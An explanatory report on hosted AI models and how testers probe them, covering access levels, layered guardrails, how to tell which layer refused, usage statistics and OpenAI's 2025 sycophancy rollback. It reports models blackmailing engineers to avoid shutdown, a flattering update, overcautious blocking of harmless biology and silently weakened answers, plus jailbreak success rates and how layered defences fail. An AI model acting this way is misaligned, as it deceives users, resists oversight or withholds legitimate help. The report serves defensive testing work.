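# The model use phase: how people use hosted AI models and test them for vulnerabilities

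## What the model use phase is

The model use phase is the stage of an AI model's life when people send requests directly to it through an interface its creator runs, or test it there for weaknesses. It includes both a person asking ChatGPT for a recipe in a browser and a researcher testing there whether the model will help with something it should refuse. These models are mostly foundation models, which a company trains on very broad data and people use for many different tasks. A *hosted model* is one that runs on its creator's machines, so users never have a copy.

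The term comes from the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), a briefing paper that its AI Governance Alliance wrote with IBM Consulting. The paper responds to practical confusion about *guardrails*, the technical or procedural measures meant to prevent harmful model behaviour, such as a filter on the model's answers or a review that staff must complete before release. Developers broadly agreed that guardrails mattered, but it was unclear who should answer for each one, how well it worked, and at which stage it belonged. The framework lists the stages in order and assigns people to each.

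### Phases and actors

There are six phases. In data management, the creator gathers and documents the training data. In the building phase, it designs, trains and checks the model, ending with an internal audit and approval. In the release phase, it decides how much of the model outsiders can access and on what terms. After release, a company may fit the model to a particular task (adaptation) and then build it into a product (integration). Alternatively, people may use the model as the creator offers it, which is the model use phase.

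The World Economic Forum also names four actors. The *creator* designs, builds and releases the model. The *adapter* tailors it to a specific task. The *model user*, whether a business or an individual, interacts with the model through the creator's own interface, while the *application user* interacts with a product built around an adapted model. The framework adds two secondary roles, both carried out before release: validators, who work inside the creator's or adapter's organisation, and auditors, who come from outside to certify the model. Outside testers who examine the model after release have no separate title and count as a kind of model user, which affects how the system treats them.

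The definition covers only hosted models. A person who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop may have the same conversation, but the model's creator is no longer involved.

### How much of the model outsiders can reach

The framework takes its range of access levels from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which set out six levels, from models that no outsider can access to models that anyone can examine in full. The World Economic Forum kept five and left out gradual release, in which a creator opens a system in stages. Readers need two terms to understand these levels. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. An *API* (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.

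| Access type | What outsiders get | What the creator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a product with the model somewhere behind it | Control all use |
| Hosted | A place to type requests and read answers | Block responses, track use, withdraw access, change the system |
| API | Requests sent by software, sometimes with tools for adapting the model | Much the same, including limits on the rate of requests |
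| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Set licence terms; tracking is difficult |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Very little once the release is out |

A creator that hosts its model handles every request on its own machines. This lets it block the response to a sensitive query before the user sees it, record how people use the model and use those records to improve it, and close accounts. It can also change the system at any time, by tightening a filter or replacing the model behind the interface, without asking users to install anything.

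A creator that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Solaiman notes that users of a downloaded model can weaken or switch off controls such as content filters. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues add in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that developers of open models cannot mitigate a vulnerability after release. A creator can also lose control by accident. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

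Hosting makes a model harder for outsiders to examine. Users can do little more than enter inputs and observe outputs. They may not know what they are examining, since an interface can hide layers on top of the model, such as content filters. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues warn in *Beyond Release* (2025) that these layers can skew the impression of how well the model itself performs. When a hosted system refuses a request, users often can't tell from the screen whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The system may also have changed by the time a tester repeats an attempt a month later.

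### Why direct use rests on the creator's guardrails

The phase matters for safety because, according to the World Economic Forum, the guardrails from the building and release phases have to be good enough for model users, who interact with the model directly. It contrasts them with adapters, who can add further guardrails to suit their intended use.

For example, suppose a woman asks a pharmacy chain's app how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous. The pharmacy has built the app's assistant on a creator's model. It knows that its customers ask about medicines they have bought and that a pharmacist is on duty, so it can write a narrow rule, such as sending every question about overdose to the pharmacist. The rule can also be strict, because hardly anyone uses a pharmacy app to ask such questions for other reasons, such as researching a crime novel. If the rule misses her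 question, the creator's own guardrails may still catch it.

Now she types the same sentence into the creator's chat page. There is no pharmacist or pharmacy rule there, so the only guardrails are the ones the creator trained into the model or added at release. These are harder to get right than the pharmacy's rule because nurses, parents who have found an open packet, novelists and people at risk of harming themselves all send the same words, and the creator usually cannot tell which of them is asking. A rule as strict as the pharmacy's would keep the nurse from getting the help she needs, but a looser one might put someone at risk of self-harm in more danger.

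A model protected only by its creator's safeguards can still have several layers of protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, it does less damage. But they all depend on the same company's view of what is dangerous and its willingness to spend money on the problem.

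People are not necessarily safer in an adapted product, because an adapter can add guardrails but may add none. Some adapters make the model less safe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) that removes safeguards among the known weaknesses. When people use a model directly, no one else's guardrails can cover a gap in the creator's, which is why the framework urges creators to put protections in early. For testers, this means that a result from the creator's chat page does not carry over to a product built on the same model, or vice versa.

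### One channel for users and testers

The framework puts ordinary use and vulnerability testing in the same phase, which makes technical sense because both involve sending text through the same interface. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker they call the black-box prompt user, who has the same access to the model as every paying customer. This attacker can send prompts and observe outputs, and may know which family the model belongs to, but can't see the hidden instructions or the weights.

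*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation from the defender's side. End users have legitimate credentials and work inside an interface that the company wants them to use, so measures that keep strangers out of a network don't protect against them. The remaining defenses are checking inputs, filtering outputs and limiting what the system has permission to do.

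A tester could send the painkiller question word for word to see whether the model directs a person in danger towards help, and nothing in the wording would mark it as a test. Saying "this is a test" would not prove it, since an attacker can type that too. The pattern of requests gives some information, because a person who sends hundreds of variations and adjusts each one to the last answer does not look like an ordinary user. But the pattern does not reveal the person's motive. Unless the creator has made some separate arrangement, the system has to treat the honest tester as it would treat the attacker, and it may well block both.

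Testing through the public channel is useful because the tester meets the same obstacles as an attacker with the same access, and that access can be enough to do harm. Solaiman pointed out in 2023 that systems can be open to attack by people who can only send queries.

### Jailbreaks, red teaming and vulnerabilities

A *jailbreak* is a prompting technique that bypasses a model's guardrails. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies it as a direct prompting attack, which the system's primary user carries out by sending queries. It differs from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gets the system to treat the attacker's text as instructions. That text may be in a web page or email that the model reads for an innocent user. The two can overlap, but in a jailbreak the user is usually the one who wants the forbidden answer.

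*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. NIST describes it as a structured effort to test a system, including for unforeseen behaviour.

In tests of hosted models, a *vulnerability* is a reproducible way to make the system do something its guardrails are meant to prevent, such as a jailbreak that works repeatedly. Natanzi and Tang's definition includes weaknesses that somebody can trigger by accident, so a harmless question that reliably draws out a dangerous answer also counts.

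The word "vulnerability" comes from computer security, where it usually means something more tangible. *A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) gives the standard example, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker may use this to run harmful code. The defect is in the program's code, so a programmer can find the faulty lines, add a check on the length of the data, and confirm that the attack no longer works.

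A jailbreak can seldom be fixed by correcting a line of code. The behaviour comes from the model's weights as a whole, and it is often hard to explain why a particular failure occurred. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They cite adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. Because a creator can block one wording of a jailbreak while similar wordings still work, they recommend recording the general class of attack separately from each specific instance.

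AI vendors may not count a problem found in testing as a bug. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines vendors' policies on outside reports of flaws, including bug bounties, which pay for such reports. Seven vendors excluded some AI vulnerabilities because they considered the supposed attack expected model behaviour. Five cited a lack of reproducibility, and two, including OpenAI, said a direct fix was impossible.

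This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because ordinary computing also has flaws that nobody can patch in general, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry blocks known attacks on these flaws where it can, makes new ones harder and adds further layers of defence. Creators of hosted models do much the same. Some researchers still think AI systems are fundamentally different and need their own reporting centres. Sinha and colleagues disagree, because attackers take the easiest route, whatever discipline it belongs to. Their argument is a good one for hosted systems, which combine a model with a lot of conventional software. For example, a filter that fails because of a programming error is an ordinary bug, even if the result looks just like a jailbreak.

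### Where the scheme is loose

The Presidio framework highlights guardrails for building, release and adaptation, but not for the use phase. Under release, as part of "use restriction", it includes tools that filter content, reject harmful prompts or stop the model from responding, although these tools operate whenever someone uses the model. This classification makes sense if a phase marks the point at which the creator puts a guardrail in place, but it doesn't reliably show when the guardrail acts. The World Economic Forum similarly assigns red teaming to the building phase, although its definition of the use phase includes testing for vulnerabilities and it acknowledges that red teaming may miss unknown risks before mass release.

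The distinction between hosted and API access has also become less clear. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted system and opened it through an API seven months later. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) puts both into a single release type, "Restricted API and Hosted Access". A programmer who sends prompts through an API without adding anything of her own is in nearly the same position as someone using the chat page. Once she builds a product on it for other people, she becomes an adapter. For a tester, the type of connection matters less than whether another company's guardrails stand between the user and the creator.

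The 2026 scheme from Batzolis and colleagues is much finer, with 32 stages across four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. Input validation and output filtering are separate stages in the application layer, where they run, while red teaming is in the model layer. This helps a tester identify which component failed. It is less helpful for deciding who was responsible for protecting the user, because primary accountability passes from the model's provider to a deployer where the application layer begins, and in direct use the provider and deployer are the same company.

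## The guardrails a prompt meets on its way through a hosted model

To find out which component of a hosted system failed, a tester has to know its components and the order in which a request reaches them. Creators tend not to disclose this. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) note in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* that the exact defences of commercial providers remain proprietary. One exception is Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026 and has described at some length.

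Suppose a developer pastes the code for her company's login page into Fable 5 and asks whether anyone could break in. This is a normal part of her job, but someone who had stolen the code could send the same prompt.

### Before the model answers

The creator's servers first check whether the developer has an account, which models it can use and whether it has sent too many requests. Creators set up these checks around release, and the developer notices them only if her account fails one. The checks use only the creator's records, which contain little about who she is or what she wants. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended the model for everyone.

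The creator's software then places its own instructions, the *system prompt*, ahead of her question. Rewriting this text is a quick way to close a gap because staff don't have to retrain the model. Shortly before Fable 5's release, for example, Anthropic added an instruction to decline questions about doses and combinations of illegal drugs, even when the user presents them as harm reduction, while still giving information that could save a life in the moment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing the model, credits the change with a significant improvement. But a system prompt is only more text for the model to process, so it helps only if the model follows it.

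The developer doesn't see the system prompt in her conversation. Anthropic does publish its system prompts, though, and doesn't count getting the model to reveal them as a security problem. Programmers who use the API can send requests without a system prompt, so they may get a different answer from the same model.

The prompt next reaches the safety classifier. In the simplest design, an input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model writes anything. The weakness of this design is that the classifier has to rate a question without the answer, and the same question can lead to a harmless or a dangerous answer.

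Fable 5's cyber classifier has two stages. First, a *probe*, a small detector that takes little compute, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe therefore works only while the model is running. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. To train the system, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and kept adding attacks generated by its automated red-teamers.

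A classifier can miss the early part of a long task, when each step still looks ordinary. Anthropic tested for this with ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build a working attack on a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model ran with its safeguards off for up to 300 turns, while Anthropic recorded what Fable 5's classifiers flagged. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so a model could do a good deal of work before being detected.

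### How the model learns to refuse

If no classifier stops the request, the response depends on what the model learned in training. Safety training takes place in the building phase, and its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. The creator uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer, then repeatedly adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to working malware, such refusals score well and become more likely. The World Economic Forum warns that RLHF can also introduce new biases.

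Collecting human ratings takes time, so creators also use language models as raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic now also trains Claude on documents that reflect these principles, on conversations that apply them to difficult questions, and in varied practice environments.

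Training models against automatic graders has recently produced strong laboratory results. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that uses several automatic signals to reward a model for safe reasoning, with OpenAI's GPT-4o grading responses during training. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, one small open model went from resisting 84% of attacks to resisting 100%. In a separate test with three published attack methods, the defence stopped 97.33% of attempts on average, so about one in 37 still worked. The paper also checks GPT-4o's grades against human ones, which matters because a model trained against an automatic grader can pick up the grader's blind spots. It is unclear how well these results carry over to a large hosted model facing people who have weeks to look for a gap.

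Learned refusal has gaps partly because training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge. It only makes the model less likely to use that knowledge, and an unusual prompt can make it more likely again. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju take two further explanations from Wei and colleagues (2023). The first is *competing objectives*. Creators train the same model to be helpful and to be safe, and a user can word a request so that the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. The model's general training data covers a much wider range of subjects than its safety examples do, so it may be able to answer a request it hasn't learned to refuse.

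Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own models. Researchers had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses this behaviour as a case study of how well safety training generalises. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat. Anthropic now believes that the bad behaviour came mainly from the model's general training and that the later training failed to discourage it. Blackmail by an AI agent is a different problem from answering a forbidden question, but the case suggests that testers can learn little from good behaviour in chat about how a model will behave in situations that don't look like chat.

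The trained model has an advantage over a filter that checks single messages because it works with the whole conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. It could not have done so if the requests had come from separate accounts. When the model itself declines, the user gets an ordinary written reply, often with reasons, though the developer with the login page would more likely get a list of things to fix.

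### Once there is an answer to check

An output classifier examines what the model writes. Some systems check the complete answer before delivering it, and some make the model try again until an answer passes. Others check the text as it streams to the user and can stop it partway, leaving the user with an incomplete answer.

Reading the answer alone is not enough either, because a reply such as a single number can't be interpreted without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which Anthropic researchers describe the design behind Fable 5's classifiers, therefore uses *exchange classifiers*, which rate the response together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers had increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The newer system adds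 about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The test was for universal jailbreaks, so an attack that succeeded on only three of the eight questions would have counted as a failed attack.

If a classifier blocks the developer's question in the Fable 5 app, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells her about the switch. She will probably still get useful help with her login page. Through the API, a blocked question by default gets only a reason for the block, but programmers can turn on the fallback. The fallback protects against misuse by having a less capable model answer, so it doesn't prevent harm that Opus 4.8 is capable of, and the system relies on that model's own guardrails to do so.

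Users don't always learn that a guardrail has affected their answer. At its launch, Fable 5 silently gave weaker answers to people who asked for help with building frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash. Anthropic then replaced the silent weakening with a visible downgrade to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick change but argued that it did not fully restore trust. A tester may therefore get a poor answer because of a guardrail even if the system reports none.

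After the conversation, Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse, which it calls offline monitoring. Because this step can draw on many conversations at once, it should detect patterns that would hardly stand out in a single question, such as a user asking about the login pages of a hundred companies. The user has already received the answers by then, so monitoring can only limit further harm. The user notices nothing unless the model's creator acts on the account.

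### The safety margin

Every classifier lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. A creator can let fewer harmful requests through by accepting that more harmless ones will be blocked. If we picture the classifier's rating as a scale from clearly safe to clearly harmful, the creator moves the blocking threshold towards the safe end, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. The requests between the new threshold and the first truly worrying ones make up the safety margin. Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than that of any model it had launched before. The company sorts cyber requests into four categories.

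| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
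| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The developer's question falls somewhere in the middle, and where depends on facts that neither she nor the classifier has when she asks. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, and counts searches for flaws they could find as low-risk. But how hard a flaw is to find becomes clear only once someone has found it. What other models can find also changes whenever another company releases a better one. A test result about this category therefore needs a date, because a request that should be blocked now may count as low-risk a few months later.

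The margin also matters when testers get past a block. If a jailbreak gets the system to do routine debugging that the classifier had stopped, it has defeated the classifier without obtaining anything Anthropic considers dangerous. The company thinks the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June 2026 were minor in this sense. That may be right, but it relies on the developer's own judgment of where the margin ends.

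Fable 5's margin has been disruptive for its users. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, and Understanding AI used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. The company said under 5% of sessions had a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-alarm rate.

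A creator can shrink the margin by moving the threshold back, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that is better at telling requests apart. Anthropic tried the second approach for biology. It rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company also says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't say how often the classifier misses such content. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from the classifier getting better at telling requests apart.

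### Same model, different access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released the model to everyone as Fable 5, with the added classifiers, and to a few vetted partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The first partners came from Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how much capability the classifiers block. Anthropic asked models to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, in a test setup without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber tests, so Anthropic concluded that its users get roughly Opus 4.8's cyber capability and did not report separate cyber scores for it.

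This arrangement is a form of *tiered access*, in which the creator decides how much help to give based on who is asking. In a middle tier, when Fable 5 blocks security professionals' dual-use work, Anthropic directs them to Opus 4.8, with access through its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists, with more permissive safeguards for biology.

A penetration tester differs from a criminal in having the system owner's permission, which no classifier can determine from the text. Tiers help because vetting can establish some of this in advance. But the creator then relies on the vetting and on each partner's own security, since anyone who gets into a partner's account can use the model without the extra classifiers. A tester should record which tier an account belonged to, because a failure in Mythos 5 may be impossible to reproduce in Fable 5.

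### Do layers multiply protection?

Anthropic calls its combination of safeguards *defence in depth* and describes the result as very difficult to misuse. A simple calculation seems to support this. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests go through two layers that each miss 10%. The first layer lets 100 through and the second lets through 10 of those, so the combined miss rate is 1%.

The calculation is correct only if the two layers' misses are independent, meaning that a request which gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If the second layer misses half of what the first missed, 50 requests get through, which is 5%. If it has exactly the same blind spots, all 100 get through and it adds nothing. In general:

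*share that gets through = share the first layer misses × share of those misses that the second layer also misses*

The tester needs to know how the second layer performs on the requests that get past the first, because its overall miss rate can be badly misleading. In a hosted model, the layers are likely to miss some of the same requests. The same company writes the rules for every layer and may leave the same danger out of all of them. A request that looks harmless enough to get past the model may also get past a classifier.

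In Anthropic's published tests of its first-generation classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's safety training alone and 4.4% of the time once Anthropic added the classifiers. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (4.4 divided by 86), which makes them a very good second layer, at least against the attacks in that test.

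The system prompt is a weaker guardrail. Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model gave a harmful response to 3.06% of them without a system prompt and to 1.49% with the one from the Claude app. The instructions left about half of the failures, much like the 5% case above. This is unsurprising because they depend on the same trained model whose failures they are meant to correct.

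In the same test without a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave harmful responses to 2.91% of requests, which is indistinguishable from Fable 5's 3.06% given the margins of error, even though Fable 5 had its extra classifiers switched on and Mythos 5 didn't. This is probably because these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, while most of the test was about other subjects, so they add no protection against most harmful requests.

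The probe and the larger classifier should also be counted as one layer, because the larger classifier receives only what the probe flags, and any request that the probe misses gets through. If the probe misses 10% of harmful requests and the larger classifier clears 10% of the harmful ones it receives, the total missed is 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%, which is worse than either stage alone. The creator uses two stages to save money and reduce false alarms, but has to make the probe very sensitive to keep the misses down. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flags about 5.5% of exchanges. Given the final refusal rate of 0.05%, this suggests that the system blocks only about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe flags.

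All these percentages describe a fixed set of requests, but attackers learn from each block and change their next attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took a few hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards that worked on single questions. In about two more days it extended the jailbreak to multi-step tasks, though it could not reliably get the model to complete long ones. UK AISI called these results interim. They fit the view that extra layers mainly increase the time and skill an attack requires, which a miss rate doesn't measure.

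### Working out which layer responded

A tester using the chat page sees little more than the wording of a refusal and any notice that another model has taken over, while the API provides more information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six of the company's models with classifiers that can decline requests, including newer ones such as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and explains how their responses record a refusal.

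| What comes back | Most likely source | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| An error code instead of a response | A check on the form of the input, or on copyright | It says little about safety |
| A response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" | A safety classifier | Harmless work in the same field can trigger it |
| A response marked as a refusal, with no category | A classifier whose reason has no named category | It may have come from the model |
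| An ordinary reply that declines the request | The trained model | The system prompt may have caused it |
| An answer that names a different model | Fallback after a classifier block | The block may have happened earlier in the conversation |

Refusals without a category are hard to interpret because Anthropic's own pages differ. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates classifier refusals, which carry the special mark, from the model's own, which arrive as standard text. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that both kinds carry the mark and that the category shows which classifier acted. A tester should save the complete response, including the fields the chat page never displays, and not rely on the mark alone.

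Fallback can spoil a test without the tester noticing. After a conversation has fallen back once, the API may send later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour, with no new refusal. If a streamed answer is interrupted partway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so what looks like one answer may come from two models. A tester who checks only the first response could attribute Opus 4.8's behaviour to Fable 5.

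Test software can hide the difference as well. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the guide to this feature in its testing tool Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a task the model tried and failed. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would make a blocked model look incapable. Inspect has a setting that raises an error at each refusal. The guide also says that the category of the original refusal is lost when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic documents a field that holds it. The two documents may describe different versions of the interface, so it is worth checking a real response before planning an analysis around that field.

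Testers can't learn everything from outside, even if they save every field. If an early layer blocks a request, they can't tell how the later layers would have handled it. If a harmful request succeeds, they can't tell whether the probe missed it or the probe flagged it and the larger classifier cleared it, and the two failures need different repairs. Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this for other companies' chatbots by timing the responses, and inferred from delays that several services filtered both inputs and outputs. Timing can suggest that a filter exists, but it can't show which rule the filter applied. Finding that out requires running the same requests again with one layer switched off, which only the creator can allow.

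## What people ask hosted models and which failures ordinary use reveals

It is better for testers to find out what people ask a hosted model before deciding how far their tests should depart from ordinary use. A list of every dangerous request they can think of will leave out ordinary conversations, where some serious failures have begun.

### What people ask

The largest recent studies cover ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, then a language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, such as translation or tutoring, which the researchers grouped into seven topics.

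OpenAI now releases similar data by month. The most recent release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), classifies a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 files. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1% of requests. Since July 2024, writing had fallen from 34.1% to 21.4%, and help with programming, maths and data analysis from 13.5% to 4.6%. Requests for images and other media had risen from 2.0% to 8.8%.

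A test plan based on the 2024 shares would therefore include about three times as many tests of technical help as its current share justifies. People may well be using AI for code as much as ever, because Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming has moved to the API and to coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, neither of which these figures include.

Usage figures from one creator don't describe another's users. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while Handa and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that 33% of work-related conversations with Claude were. The percentages are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted only conversations that might involve a work task, but Chatterji and colleagues think the companies also have different kinds of users. Anthropic's method, Clio, uses automated classifiers to sort conversations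 into thousands of topics. To validate it, staff examined 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random.

Usage studies also help with the wording of individual tests. In about two-thirds of the writing requests in the 2025 study, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, so a realistic writing test often needs a pasted document. People also send messages like "10 more", which make sense only after an earlier request, so OpenAI's classifier read up to ten previous messages. A test set of complete, single questions contains neither kind of message.

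Online discussion is a poor substitute for this data. Zao-Sanders (2025) collected Reddit and Quora posts and online articles by hand and estimated that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. In OpenAI's sample, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. People are presumably more likely to post about intimate conversations with a chatbot than about routine tasks such as shortening an email.

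Before 2025, researchers relied mostly on public collections such as WildChat (2024), which contains conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share. OpenAI used WildChat to compare its classifier's labels with human ones. The collection still shows how people phrase requests, but its mix of topics no longer reflects current use.

### What the figures leave out

The 2025 study excluded accounts on business plans, logged-out ChatGPT users, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. It also excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts. It therefore probably understates use by children, conversations that people wanted to hide, and misuse that OpenAI had caught. The monthly data has similar gaps.

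Even for common topics, the reported shares are too uncertain to justify planning around a difference of a few percentage points between two topics. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compared OpenAI's two sets of figures, which use the same classifier instructions. The 2025 paper put information-seeking at 24% of use by mid-2025, but the monthly data put it at 18.3% for June 2025. The paper sampled one message per conversation, which may have given short exchanges more weight. This can't fully explain the gap, because the paper's figure for July 2024 was lower than the monthly data's, at 14% against 16.7%.

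A separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which lets researchers study use without the model's creator choosing what to release. Some labels were harder to assign than others. In the Indian part of a labelling check, agreement on whether a user was asking for information, getting a task done or expressing a feeling was only 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement on another set of labels was 0.90. Volunteers who donate their whole history may also differ from other users, and some people will not donate the conversations a safety tester most needs to see.

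Privacy rules also hide rare uses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only aggregates over more than 200 users. This is sensible protection, but a dangerous use by only 50 people would not appear separately.

For safety testers, the biggest limitation of topic labels is that they don't show whether the answer was harmful. If a user gets working malware by presenting the request as homework, a topic classifier may count the message as tutoring. Unless a safety classifier flags it, the ordinary-use figures will include this misuse.

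Many creators release much less than OpenAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including whether each had released a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts requests into categories of use. Usage data and the resulting economic impact were among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers also changed many of the questions. A tester who can't find usage figures for a model should ask its creator how many requests fall into each category. If the creator doesn't provide these counts, the test plan should state that it uses another model's figures.

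### An update that passed its tests and flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too flattering or agreeable. This behaviour appeared without anyone having to attack the model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

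OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. These ratings can reward flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

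In review, the update's results on sets of test questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with other users'. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy. No test used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

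OpenAI released the update after weighing good metrics against a few experts' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Another thousand test questions of the same kind would probably have given OpenAI the same good results. The A/B test was especially misleading because it used a measure that the fault improved. If flattery makes people rate answers more highly, a more flattering model will do better in a test based on ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

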